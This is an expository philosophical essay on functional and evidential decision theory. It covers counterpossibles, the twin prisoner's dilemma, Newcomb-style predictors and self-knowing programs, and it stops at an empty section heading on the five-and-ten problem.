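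Suppose the twins' function, f, outputs "cooperate" in this game. Since f has its outputs necessarily, there is no possible world in which it outputs "defect." The agent therefore has to evaluate a counterpossible to work out that defecting is worth 1. She has to do so whenever she uses FDT to compare two acts, because her function outputs only one of them.

The usual account of counterfactuals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, is little help here. On this account, roughly, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no possible world, every such conditional is true by default. A mathematical function has the same output in every possible world, so if f does not in fact output "defect," then "if f output 'defect,' the agent would get 1" and "if f output 'defect,' the agent would get 3" are both true.

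### The missing operator

Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true," which takes a logical sentence and changes the agent's credences to represent a scenario in which that sentence holds. They admit it is not clear how to define this operator, so they instead use Pearl's method and give the agent a graph whose arrows show what changes when a function's output changes. For the twins, the graph has an arrow from f to each player's move, and the values 2 and 1 follow directly.

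But those arrows were in question, and Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that Pearl's framework can provide them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) concludes that nobody can yet say how FDT agents could learn what they need to know, even in principle. A CDT agent could in principle run a randomized trial, assigning acts to people like her and recording the results. An experimenter can also change which function a person runs, but not what a given function outputs.

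Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either the claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when someone is predicting them and think sensibly about what follows. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician who has not settled a conjecture is treating both answers as open, and she can stop doing so when a proof arrives. An account of counterpossibles also has to cover the case where the conjecture is true and we ask what would be so if it were false.

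Soares and Fallenstein give a better example. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check was also quick to solve, much of the internet's cryptography would fail. That conditional seems correct, and it seems it would remain correct even if someone proved that P and NP differ. So some counterpossibles look better than others. Yet in 2015 Soares and Fallenstein doubted that there is a satisfactory general method for reasoning about counterpossibles, or even that the questions such a method would answer are meaningful. Yudkowsky and Soares were more confident in 2017.

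### Schwarz's three worries

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He knew of no good model for supposing that an impossible proposition is true, and he had three specific worries.

The first comes from proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives consequences until she reaches a contradiction. At each step she accepts that if there were a largest prime, the consequence would hold. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions work this way, then on the false supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

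Soares and Fallenstein found this problem in a procedure that chooses acts by searching for proofs. Suppose that the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and that the procedure must find the best act for an agent whose algorithm always outputs Low. It looks for a proof of the form "if the algorithm outputs this act, the outcome is worth 3." High is the right answer. But because the algorithm provably does not output Med, there is also a proof that if it outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it picks Med.

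One reader of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* thinks that an agent can still deduce what would follow from a different output if she chooses her starting assumption carefully. In the example, the agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one, and their programs are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. She assumes that FDT cooperates in her situation. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the computation leaves it valid, so FDT also cooperates for someone in a blue room whose twin is in a red one. Translating between the two languages never changes what a program does, so her twin cooperates. If she instead assumes that FDT defects, the same steps lead her to conclude that both defect.

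This is how a sensible person would reason, and it does not rely on statistical correlation. It works because, while deliberating, the agent does not know what FDT actually outputs and so never uses that fact. If she did, one of her two assumptions would contradict it, and anything follows from a contradiction. An agent who can prove what she will choose can use that fact, as can a philosopher who knows the output and asks which act was right, so both need a rule about which truths to set aside.

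Schwarz's second worry is that the suppositions FDT requires can violate the laws of probability. When the agent supposes that f outputs "defect," she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise it would be unclear what else to believe under that supposition. But if f in fact outputs "cooperate," elementary mathematical facts entail that it does not output "defect." She is then certain of some axioms and of something they rule out. The laws of probability forbid this, because whatever follows from a certainty must itself be certain. Yudkowsky and Soares justify FDT's formula partly by Joyce's theorem, which derives expected utility maximization from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes the agent's credences remain coherent when she supposes something.

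The third worry is about how much the supposition covers. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, but "FDT outputs A in problem P" is a claim about every time and place at which anyone uses FDT in P. One of Schwarz's examples is a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so according to FDT he should have them.

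Suppose FDT in fact outputs B in problem P and B′ in problem P′. We can also ask whether it would still have output B′ in P′ if it had output A in P. If not, an agent might have to choose A in P because of the benefits of a different act in P′.

Yudkowsky and Soares's graphs give a partial answer. The graphs have a separate node for the function's output on each input, so setting one node doesn't change the others unless an arrow connects them. However, one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples needs such arrows. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent and takes a few dozen trips to the gym, but she hates exercise and values skipping a session at $1,000. They argue that she should go today, because if nothing relevant distinguishes today from other days, she will go on those days too. Her beliefs and memories will differ slightly each time, so her function will have slightly different inputs.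 The argument works only if changing the function's output on one of those inputs also changes its output on the others, and nobody has said how similar two inputs must be for that.

### A world with false arithmetic

MacAskill raises a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He thinks such a world would be nothing like ours, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. Either its mathematics would be radically different throughout, or every mathematical statement would be true in it, since everything follows from a contradiction. Either way, it would contain no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. If the claim that the agent's function has a different output is false in the same way, she should expect a world without any of these things whenever she supposes it.

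This would undermine FDT's calculation for the twins. Give a valueless world a utility of 0, and let q be the agent's credence that f outputs "cooperate." If she supposes that it does, then with probability q she is right and gets 2, and otherwise she is imagining a valueless world. Cooperating is therefore worth 2q, and by the same reasoning defecting is worth 1 − q, so she should cooperate only if q is above one third. An agent who was already sure of either choice should then make that choice.

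Some philosophers would reject MacAskill's picture of the nearest world. They extend the Stalnaker and Lewis account with impossible worlds, which need not contain everything that follows from what is true in them. In one such world, f outputs "defect" and physics is unchanged. But in others, f outputs "defect" and both twins still cooperate, because only that one mathematical fact has changed. FDT needs the nearest world to be one where the twins' moves change while physics stays the same. Adding impossible worlds allows for such a world but does not show that it is the nearest.

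### Whichever algorithm the agent has

Schwarz wondered why the agent had to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility. Kocurek develops a similar idea. Though he is a causal decision theorist, he grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument and asks whether they depend on counterpossibles.

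In his version, an agent's algorithm δ takes a decision problem Δ and an option x and returns a number, which is the value of x in Δ. The algorithm selects the option with the highest number, written argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x). P(s ∥ A) is the agent's credence in s on the supposition that A were so, and does the same job as the counterfactual arrow in the earlier formulas. With U for utility, as before, the formula for FDT is

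FDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s ∥ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) · U(a, s).

Whether δ could have had a different output depends on what "δ" refers to. For example, when a calculator displays 7336, the sentence "the number on the calculator's display could have been odd" is true if it means that the calculator could have shown another number, but false if it means that 7336 itself could have been odd. Philosophers call the first reading *de dicto*, because it is about whatever fits the description, and the second *de re*, because it is about the thing that actually fits it.

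Yudkowsky and Soares use δ to name the function that the agent actually has. Kocurek proposes replacing it with δ̂, which stands for whatever algorithm the agent has in each possible world. "δ̂ selects two-boxing" is then true in some possible worlds and false in others, because the agent might have had a different algorithm. Kocurek argues that an FDT agent who reasons with δ̂ still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, smokes in the smoking lesion problem and stays in Damascus. This reading also suits human beings better, because most people cannot observe their own decision process or tell which function describes it, and only the reading with δ̂ includes that uncertainty in the calculation.

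The two readings give the same results for an agent who satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness:

P(δ̂ = δ ∥ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ∥ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1.

In words, the agent stays certain that her algorithm is δ, the one she actually has, both when she supposes that her algorithm, whatever it is, selects a and when she supposes that δ selects a. So under the first supposition she is certain that δ selects a, and under the second she is certain that her algorithm does. Given some modest assumptions about how supposing works, the two suppositions then lead to the same credences about everything else, so the first does not avoid counterpossibles.

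Kocurek thinks few people satisfy this condition. Someone might satisfy it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and so might a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, the agents for which researchers first developed FDT.

Even a program that knows its code can suppose that its programmers wrote something else, just as a person who knows that a coin landed heads can suppose that it landed tails. Counterfactual Robustness requires the agent to stay certain of her algorithm while she supposes a different choice. This breaks Daniel Nolan's proposed condition that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, because the agent treats a world with different mathematics as closer than one where she has a different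 algorithm.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a proposal much like Kocurek's and rejected it. In their variant, the agent asks what would happen if she made her decisions using another function. They object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function she actually has, d. For the forecast to match her choice, she would have to imagine that predictors of d forecast as if d behaved differently, which is again a counterpossible. But if she had already had another algorithm when the predictor examined her, the predictor would have modelled that one, and no mathematics would have to change. Their objection therefore applies only where the forecast would not have followed her algorithm.

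### The twins under both readings

Kocurek does not discuss the twin prisoner's dilemma, which is a harder test for his reading than the cases he does discuss. It raises the question of whether the twin's algorithm would also have been different if the agent's had been.

His treatment of the smoking lesion suggests a rule that whatever the agent's algorithm does not cause or explain stays fixed when she supposes a different algorithm. The lesion stays fixed because she was born with it. Now suppose that the agent and her twin are machines that loaded their programs from the same source code. Her algorithm does not explain her twin's, because both come from the earlier code. By the rule, her twin's algorithm also stays fixed, so her twin cooperates with the same probability p whatever she supposes about herself. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so she defects, as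 a CDT agent would.

The result changes if someone made the twin by copying the agent. The copy would have had whatever algorithm she had, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

On the other reading, the agent supposes that f itself has a certain output, so the twins' history does not matter. If the supposition holds fixed that both machines run f and work properly, their moves must match. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares insist that instances of the same function "move in subjunctive lock-step," whatever the right theory of these counterfactuals turns out to be.

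| What the agent supposes | Cooperating | Defecting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her algorithm is different, and both twins came from the same code | 2p | 2p + 1 | Defect |
| Her algorithm is different, and the twin is a copy of her | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| f itself has a different output | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues find the same split using causal graphs. In their version, both players' source code compiles into the same policy. If the agent imagines changing only the physical result of compiling the code on her own machine, her twin is unaffected and she defects. If she imagines changing how the code compiles in all cases, her twin changes too and she cooperates. They point out that an agent who considers only physical causes still defects when she chooses a policy instead of an act. Updateless CDT, their name for the theory that chooses policies this way, recommends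 one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but defecting against the twin.

A defender of Kocurek's reading could extend the supposition back to the writing of the shared code. The programmers could have written something else, and both twins would then have had different algorithms. But she would have to explain why her supposition does not also extend back to the lesion, which is among the causes of her wanting to smoke. She could instead suppose something about "the algorithm that the twins share, whatever it is." This is also an ordinary possibility, and it makes cooperating worth 2 and defecting worth 1. But she has chosen a description that includes her twin, whereas a CDT agent would choose one that does not.

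Kocurek is right that FDT's supporters don't need counterpossibles in Newcomb's problem, at least when the predictor examines the agent. But they have a reason to use counterpossibles in the twin prisoner's dilemma, since supposing that f itself is different is the simplest way to make both twins' moves change together.

### Two meanings of "not"

For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek has an answer to Schwarz's worry about probability. The worry is clearest with an outright contradiction. If an agent supposes "A and not A," she gives that sentence a credence of 1. By the laws of probability, a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts, so she must also give A and "not A" a credence of 1 each. But the same laws require these two credences to add up to 1.

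Kocurek thinks that this argument confuses two uses of "not." One belongs to the theorist who states the laws of probability, and the other to the agent whose beliefs the theorist is describing. The two uses can differ even without an impossible supposition. For instance, intuitionist logicians do not accept "A or not A" for every A. A theorist who uses classical logic can still describe an intuitionist's credences, as long as she does not assume that "or" and "not" mean the same in the intuitionist's sentences as in her own.

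He therefore uses two sets of symbols. The agent's "not" and "and" are ¬ and ∧, and the theorist's are − and ∩. Let P\* be the agent's credences after she has supposed A ∧ ¬A. In the simplest case, she is certain of a single scenario in which both of the sentences A and ¬A are true as she uses them. The theorist then writes:

- P\*(A) = 1 and P\*(¬A) = 1, so P\*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1.
- P\*(−A) = 0, because there is no chance that the scenario fails to make A true.
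- P\*(A ∩ −A) = 0, and P\*(A) + P\*(−A) = 1, as the laws of probability require.

The laws of probability hold for the theorist's symbols, and the agent's ¬ is a different operation from the one in those laws. Likewise, the FDT agent can be certain of the axioms of arithmetic and also certain that f outputs "defect," because under her supposition she does not draw every conclusion that classical logic allows. This answers the charge that her credences cannot be probabilities, but it does not determine which probabilities she should have, since P\* could give any credence to "my twin defects" and still obey every law.

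### What would make a counterpossible true

Kocurek's answer to this second problem again depends on how the agent uses words. He and Ethan Jerzak have argued elsewhere that when someone supposes something impossible, she temporarily changes what some of her words mean. On their view, to suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 is to consider an interpretation of "+" or the numerals that makes the sentence true. An agent can then evaluate a counterpossible by finding the pairs of an interpretation and a world that make the "if" clause true, and checking whether the rest of the conditional is true there as well. No impossible world has to exist, and people can plainly reason about alternative interpretations.

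But there are a vast number of interpretations, and the agent may use only the reasonable ones. Kocurek says context determines which those are, and concedes that in a sense the problem lingers. In the twin case, the agent could reinterpret "f" everywhere, so that it stands for a function that outputs defection in both her machine and her twin's. She could also reinterpret it only where it describes her own machine. Once she has chosen, the method gives both conditionals a truth value, but FDT's supporters want the first choice and still have to say why it is right.

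The other accounts that Kocurek lists also leave something unspecified. Theories with impossible worlds need an ordering of those worlds by nearness, and theories that extend causal graphs to necessary facts need a way to decide where the arrows go. He suspects that no single ordering or graph suits every case, and suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which orderings or graphs bring them the most utility in typical situations. Such agents might do well, but that would not show that the counterpossibles they use are true, and two agents trained in different surroundings could end up with different ones.

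Mathematicians sometimes assign definite values to counterpossibles. Another reader of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* mentions tests that use random numbers to check whether a large number is prime. Suppose n passes such a test. To work out how likely n is to be prime, one needs to know how likely it would be to pass if it were not prime, even though it may in fact be prime. This question has a sensible answer because many numbers are not prime, and n can stand in for one of them. An FDT agent would have to decide which functions hers can stand in for. She could choose functions that differ from f only in this game, or functions that people like her might plausibly have run.

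*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids the question by replacing logical counterfactuals, which it calls FDT's "most problematic element", with ordinary conditional probability. Its agent is unsure of her own policy and everyone else's, and expects similar agents to behave similarly, so her own act is evidence about theirs. If she thinks her opponent will match her move with probability t, whichever move she makes, cooperating is worth 2t and defecting is worth t + 3(1 − t), or 3 − 2t. She therefore cooperates when t is above three quarters. This approach needs no counterpossibles, but it is a form of EDT, as the paper acknowledges, so it is open to the smoking lesion objection that Bentham's Bulldog raised in the case of the brothers.

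If FDT's supporters keep their counterpossibles, how much is settled about what would happen depends on the opponent. When the opponent is an exact copy, they can argue that both machines run the same function f, so supposing that f has a different output, while both machines still run it, changes the output for both players. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. That opponent's algorithm refers to the agent's, so its definition settles what it would do if her algorithm had a different output. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so she cooperates.

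Other algorithms correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and Soares and Fallenstein do not know how changing her output would affect those. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about this, and the accounts above give no reason to disagree. They allow "if f output 'defect,' this other function would too" to be either true or false. The agent should cooperate if the chance of a match is above three quarters and defect if it is below. An ordering of impossible worlds that treats worlds where similar functions change together as closer could put the chance above three quarters, while one that favors changing as few functions as possible could put it below.

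## Predictors that do not run the agent's algorithm

A predictor needs very little skill to create Newcomb's problem. With the usual sums in the boxes, EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and ordinary statistics can do better. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a predictor who only sorts people into groups. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor fills box B for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. This makes the predictions right about 77% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Neal thinks that only a simulation of someone's thoughts could be almost always right, but the theories already disagree at much lower levels of accuracy.

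Suppose four predictors, none of whom simulates the agent, have each been right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. One looks up her nationality, one reads a gene, one judges her character, and one runs a program similar to hers. CDT recommends taking both boxes against all four, since her choice cannot change what is in box B. If the track record is all she knows, EDT recommends taking one box against all four, because one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. FDT's recommendation against each predictor depends on whether the forecast would have been different if her decision function had a different output.

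### Nationality and genes

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Suppose, for illustration, that half the participants are Scottish and half are English, and that 90% of the Scots and 10% of the English take one box. A predictor who expects each participant to choose as most of their nation does will fill box B for every Scot and for none of the English, and will be right 90% of the time.

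This predictor knows nothing about how the agent reasons. If she is English, her box is empty whatever her function outputs, so FDT apparently tells her to take both boxes. MacAskill counts this against FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to him to depend on how the predictor works. Several commenters replied that two-boxing is plainly correct here, since no English person ever gets the million. That is a good answer if the agent knows the predictor's method.

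But the English make decisions too, and some may reason as she does. Demski suggests that a nation's habits could have a source that the agent shares, such as a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children and that is connected with their two-boxing. If one of those readers had one-boxed, the others might have done so as well. Suppose 10% of the English reason as our agent does. If they all one-boxed, the share of English one-boxers would rise from 10% to 20%, and the predictor would still leave her box empty. If more than 40% of the English reasoned as she does, the share would pass one half and her box would be full. FDT's recommendation therefore depends on how many of her compatriots would have changed their decisions along with hers. Few of them have exactly her decision function, so she needs a standard for who reasons similarly enough.

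Bentham's Bulldog describes a predictor who checks for a gene that correlates strongly with two-boxing. If the predictor simply leaves the opaque box empty for carriers, FDT recommends taking both boxes, for the same reason it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The output of the agent's decision function does not affect which genes she inherited. FDT's verdict is clearer here than against any of the other three predictors. It becomes less clear if the predictor adopted this rule after watching what carriers chose, because the rule might then have been different if people with similar decision functions had chosen differently.

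### A shrewd judge

The predictor in Parfit's hitchhiker is human. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT or EDT agent would have no reason to pay once she was in the city. She knows this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there. An FDT agent would pay, so she gets the ride.

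One reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 online essay, objects that FDT should not recommend paying a human driver, because the driver doesn't run the agent's algorithm and only notices facial expressions that happen to correlate with the agent's decision. Another reader replies that one human can probably predict another well enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares could give a better reply, because they count ordinary causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In their example, a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, and would have written a different number if the calculator had displayed one. A facial expression can record a computation in the same way. Suppose the hitchhiker works out in the desert whether she will pay, and the driver sees the result in her expression. The forecast then depends on her function's output, even if the driver doesn't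 know how she reached it. If she hasn't thought about paying, and the driver merely decides that she has an honest face, the forecast doesn't depend on her function's output and FDT gives her no reason to pay. Sjölander similarly distinguishes predictors who use fixed traits, such as age, sex and education, from predictors who use things a person's decision theory can affect, such as eye movements and body language.

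Most human judges use some of each. Let d be the probability that the judge's forecast follows the agent's function, and let p be the probability that box B is full when it does not. In Newcomb's problem, FDT then assigns these values:

- One-boxing is worth (d + (1 − d) × p) × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing is worth (1 − d) × p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

One-boxing is better by d × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the agent should take one box if d is above 0.001. The agent cannot infer d from the judge's record. A judge who is right 90% of the time might follow people's reasoning in 80% of cases and guess at random in the rest, giving a d of 0.8. Another judge with the same record might rely entirely on face shape, giving a d of zero. The randomized trial that distinguishes predictors from lesions would also tell the two judges apart, because only the first judge's forecasts would tend to follow the assignment.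 The agent may not know the trial's result, but there is usually a fact about d that determines FDT's recommendation.

### Similar programs

The fourth predictor runs a program similar but not identical to the agent's, such as a simplified copy or a neighboring version of the same AI model. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say that all instances of the same function vary together. If only those instances do, then d is zero for any program that computes even a slightly different function, and FDT recommends taking both boxes against nearly every realistic predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an imperfect model lowers d but does not make it zero. With a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, FDT recommends one-boxing whenever d is above 0.001, so they don't need to measure d precisely,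 but they do need a reason to think that it isn't zero.

Suppose the agent's program has one module that estimates what each act is worth and another that adjusts the estimates for risk. The predictor's program has the same estimating module but adjusts for risk differently, and both programs in fact output "one box." If the agent's program had output "two boxes" because its estimating module worked differently, the predictor's program would probably have done so too. If the difference had been in the agent's risk module, the predictor's program would still have output "one box." The supposition that the agent's function outputs "two boxes" is compatible with both cases, so d could be close to one or equal to zero. Reading the code more closely won't settle which, since we have already assumed that we know what every module does. An experimenter could rewrite a module and run both programs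 again, but would first have to decide which module to rewrite.

The measure of similarity that Bentham's Bulldog asks for would have to ignore irrelevant similarities, such as two people making similar jokes, and it could not just be the correlation between their final decisions.

### Why correlation is not enough

Correlation would be the obvious measure to use. The agent could ask how much money she would expect to have if she learned that her function outputs "one box," and compare that with what she would expect if it outputs "two boxes." This replaces the counterfactual in FDT's formula with a conditional probability:

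Σₛ P(s ∣ δ = a) · U(a, s).

Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT along these lines, which some of the theory's supporters hope to develop. This version no longer treats a simulation differently from a gene. If the agent learned that her function outputs "one box," she would think it unlikely that she carries the gene for two-boxing, so she would take one box against the gene predictor. By the same reasoning, she would refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

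Bentham's Bulldog points out that FDT would then be updateless EDT, which recommends whatever EDT would have ranked best before the agent observed anything. This can be worse than ordinary EDT. Suppose that half of all people carry the gene, and that 90% of non-carriers but only 10% of carriers are disposed to take one box, even after a test tells them whether they have it. An agent learns from the test that she is a carrier, so she knows that her box is empty. Ordinary EDT recommends taking both boxes, which gets her $1,000. Updateless EDT recommends taking only the empty box, because it uses her credences from before the test, which give the disposition to one-box an expected value of $900,000 and the disposition to two-box an expected value of $101,000.

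*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses correlation more selectively. Its agent updates her beliefs only about decision functions that are correlated with her own, and about whatever those functions control. Genes and lesions are not decision functions, so she can ignore them. But if a clerk looks up each person's gene and fills the boxes accordingly, the clerk's decisions are correlated with the agent's, so the agent has to take one box. The lesion-checking algorithm that Bentham's Bulldog proposed causes the same problem.

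### From a regularity to a predictor

MacAskill bases his discontinuity argument on cases like the clerk's. Suppose a physical condition, S, makes people more likely to take one box and also causes money to be in the box. If S does this on its own, the link between the choice and the money is a mere statistical regularity, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose S has this effect only because another agent examines it and puts in the money. MacAskill assumes that FDT's defenders would now recommend one-boxing, and asks why the other agent should make a difference. There are also many cases in between, where the other agent only partly understands what it is doing.

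One commenter, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, denies that FDT would change its recommendation, because S does not depend on the agent's decision, whoever examines it. This is a good reply, and it matches what FDT recommends against the gene predictor. But MacAskill also describes a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor with a model of the agent. Somewhere in the series FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

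Defenders of FDT answer that every theory that maximizes something has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, as in Demski's example, a very small change can reverse their order. Similarly, if a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent faces, a slight change in the coin's bias can change what CDT recommends. The commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* imagines a traveler choosing between two hotels while the price of the more expensive one slowly falls. The traveler switches hotels at some price, and this does not seem strange.

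These switches are harmless because the options are almost equally good where they occur. FDT's switch would be harmless too if d rose gradually along MacAskill's series. The advantage of one-boxing, d × $1,000,000 − $1,000, would then pass through zero without a jump, and an agent who took both boxes when d was 0.0011 would lose only $100 in expectation. But if a process either runs the agent's algorithm or does not, d jumps from zero to nearly one at a single step, which raises the advantage of one-boxing by almost $1,000,000. The hotel comparison therefore works only if dependence comes in degrees, and FDT's supporters have no measure of those degrees for processes that merely resemble the agent.

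The traveler can also look up the price of a room. Two people could agree about every physical detail of S and still disagree about d, and neither could point to anything the other had overlooked. The reply shows that a theory can reasonably have a threshold, but not that there is a fact about where the threshold lies. Pragmatic FDT places it where the agent can find and exploit a match between the two processes, so its location depends on her abilities.

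### Which group the agent belongs to

EDT avoids these questions because it uses only the agent's conditional credences. But those credences depend on what else she knows about herself. Neal emphasizes that EDT has to use her credence that the forecast is right given her choice and everything else she knows, not just the predictor's general record. Ellery Eells made a similar distinction between beliefs about a randomly selected participant and beliefs about the particular person deciding.

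The nationality predictor shows how much this matters. The table gives EDT's values for an English agent in four states of knowledge.

| What the agent knows or believes | One box | Both boxes | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the predictor is right 90% of the time | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| That the predictor fills the box for Scots only, and that she is English | $0 | $1,000 | Both boxes |
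| That the predictor goes by nationality, but not which nation one-boxes; she thinks she is typically English | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| The same, but she thinks her choice reveals nothing about other English people | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |

In the second row, she conditions on being English, and the probability of a full box falls to zero whatever she does. In the last two rows, she initially thinks it equally likely that 90% or 10% of the English take one box. If she is typical, taking one box is evidence that most English people do the same, and the probability of a full box rises to 0.9. If she is not typical, the probability stays at 0.5. Neal discusses a similar case, in which a new philosophy graduate student who used to be a military intelligence officer has to decide whether her own choice is a good guide to what philosophy students do.

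This is a form of the reference class problem. The probability of an event can depend on how we classify it, and we can classify any event in many ways. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for defining probabilities as frequencies. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects some theories on which probabilities are degrees of belief. Other versions of those theories seem to avoid the problem, but he thinks they do so by explaining too little about why probabilities should guide us.

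Sjölander notes that the usual notation for EDT does not distinguish a population average from the agent's own model of that average. If EDT uses the population average, someone has to choose the population. If it uses the agent's model, nobody has to choose a population for her, but two agents with the same evidence might reach different verdicts.

In a reference class made up only of EDT followers with the same information, everyone would make the same choice, so choices could not correlate with a gene. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this point about the smoking lesion problem. The correlation there has to come from people who decide in some other way, so an EDT agent who knows this has a reason to doubt that it applies to her.

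### What the agent knows of her own motives

The tickle defense, which Eells used to argue that EDT permits smoking, also applies to the gene predictor. Suppose the gene works by giving people an urge to take both boxes, and that 90% of people who feel the urge are carriers. An agent who notices the urge is 90% confident that she has the gene, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. The opaque box is full with probability 0.1 whichever option she chooses. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $100,000 and two-boxing has one of $101,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. The defense fails if the gene affects her reasoning in ways she cannot notice.

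Even in a real experiment, it can be hard to tell whether the defense applies. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and that 92% of people who took only box B had found a bonus in it, compared with 17% of people who took both boxes. The program did not exist. Of the participants, 65% took only box B. The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggests that they believed the program had detected whatever caused their initial inclinations. If so, EDT would have recommended taking both boxes, because they already knew their inclinations. Neal sees little reason to think that they believed this about the program.

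Ahmed and Neal disagree about what the participants believed, which is a factual question. Most of the variation in EDT's recommendations likewise comes from differences in what the agent believes. The English agent changing her mind when she learns how the predictor works is no more mysterious than someone taking an umbrella after seeing the forecast. The last two rows of the table are harder, because her evidence may not determine how typical she should think she is. Here EDT inherits an indeterminacy that Bayesians accept about credences in general. CDT avoids it in Newcomb's problem only because taking both boxes is better whatever the probability that box B is full.

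But the agent can reduce this indeterminacy by learning more. She could find out how people with backgrounds like hers have chosen, and if she knew everything the predictor knew, she would know whether the box was full and would not need a reference class. By contrast, an FDT agent facing a program similar to her own could know every line of both programs and still not know whether the predictor's output would have changed with hers, unless, as Demski suggests, the answer is partly up to her, like a prior.

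## Evidential decision theory when the agent can know its own choice

Learning more usually helps an EDT agent, but becoming certain which act she will choose can hurt her, because EDT then no longer assigns a value to any other act.

Suppose a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table. An agent who cares only about money may take one of them. For the $10, the conditional probability in EDT's formula is:

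P(gets $10 ∣ takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10).

If she is sure that she keeps whatever she takes, and thinks there is a 30% chance that she will take the $10, the formula gives 0.3/0.3 = 1, so taking the $10 is worth $10. The result is the same if the chance is 1%. But if she is certain that she will take the $5, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. EDT then ranks the $10 neither above nor below the $5, and gives no grounds for criticizing her for taking the $5.

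### Programs that know their own code

People are seldom certain what they will do, but a computer program could be. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will select exactly one act, and a sufficiently accurate description of the environment includes the program. Every other act therefore has probability zero for anyone who believes the description.

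The program can reach this point without observing itself. Standard probability theory requires an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1 (Demski and Garrabrant 2019, *Embedded Agency*). A program's output on a given input follows logically from its code, so an ideal Bayesian that knows its own code knows its choice before it starts to deliberate. Demski was referring to this problem when he replied to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that EDT has trouble with programs that can prove too much about themselves.

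EDT's difficulty is narrower than FDT's, because EDT leaves the values of other acts undefined only once the agent knows her choice, while FDT needs counterpossibles whether or not she knows what her function outputs. Demski and Garrabrant think the choice between two bills shows that nobody can yet explain how an agent works out the consequences of acts it will not perform, even when it knows everything else about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. They do not expect future machines to get stuck on that choice.

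### The five-and-ten problem

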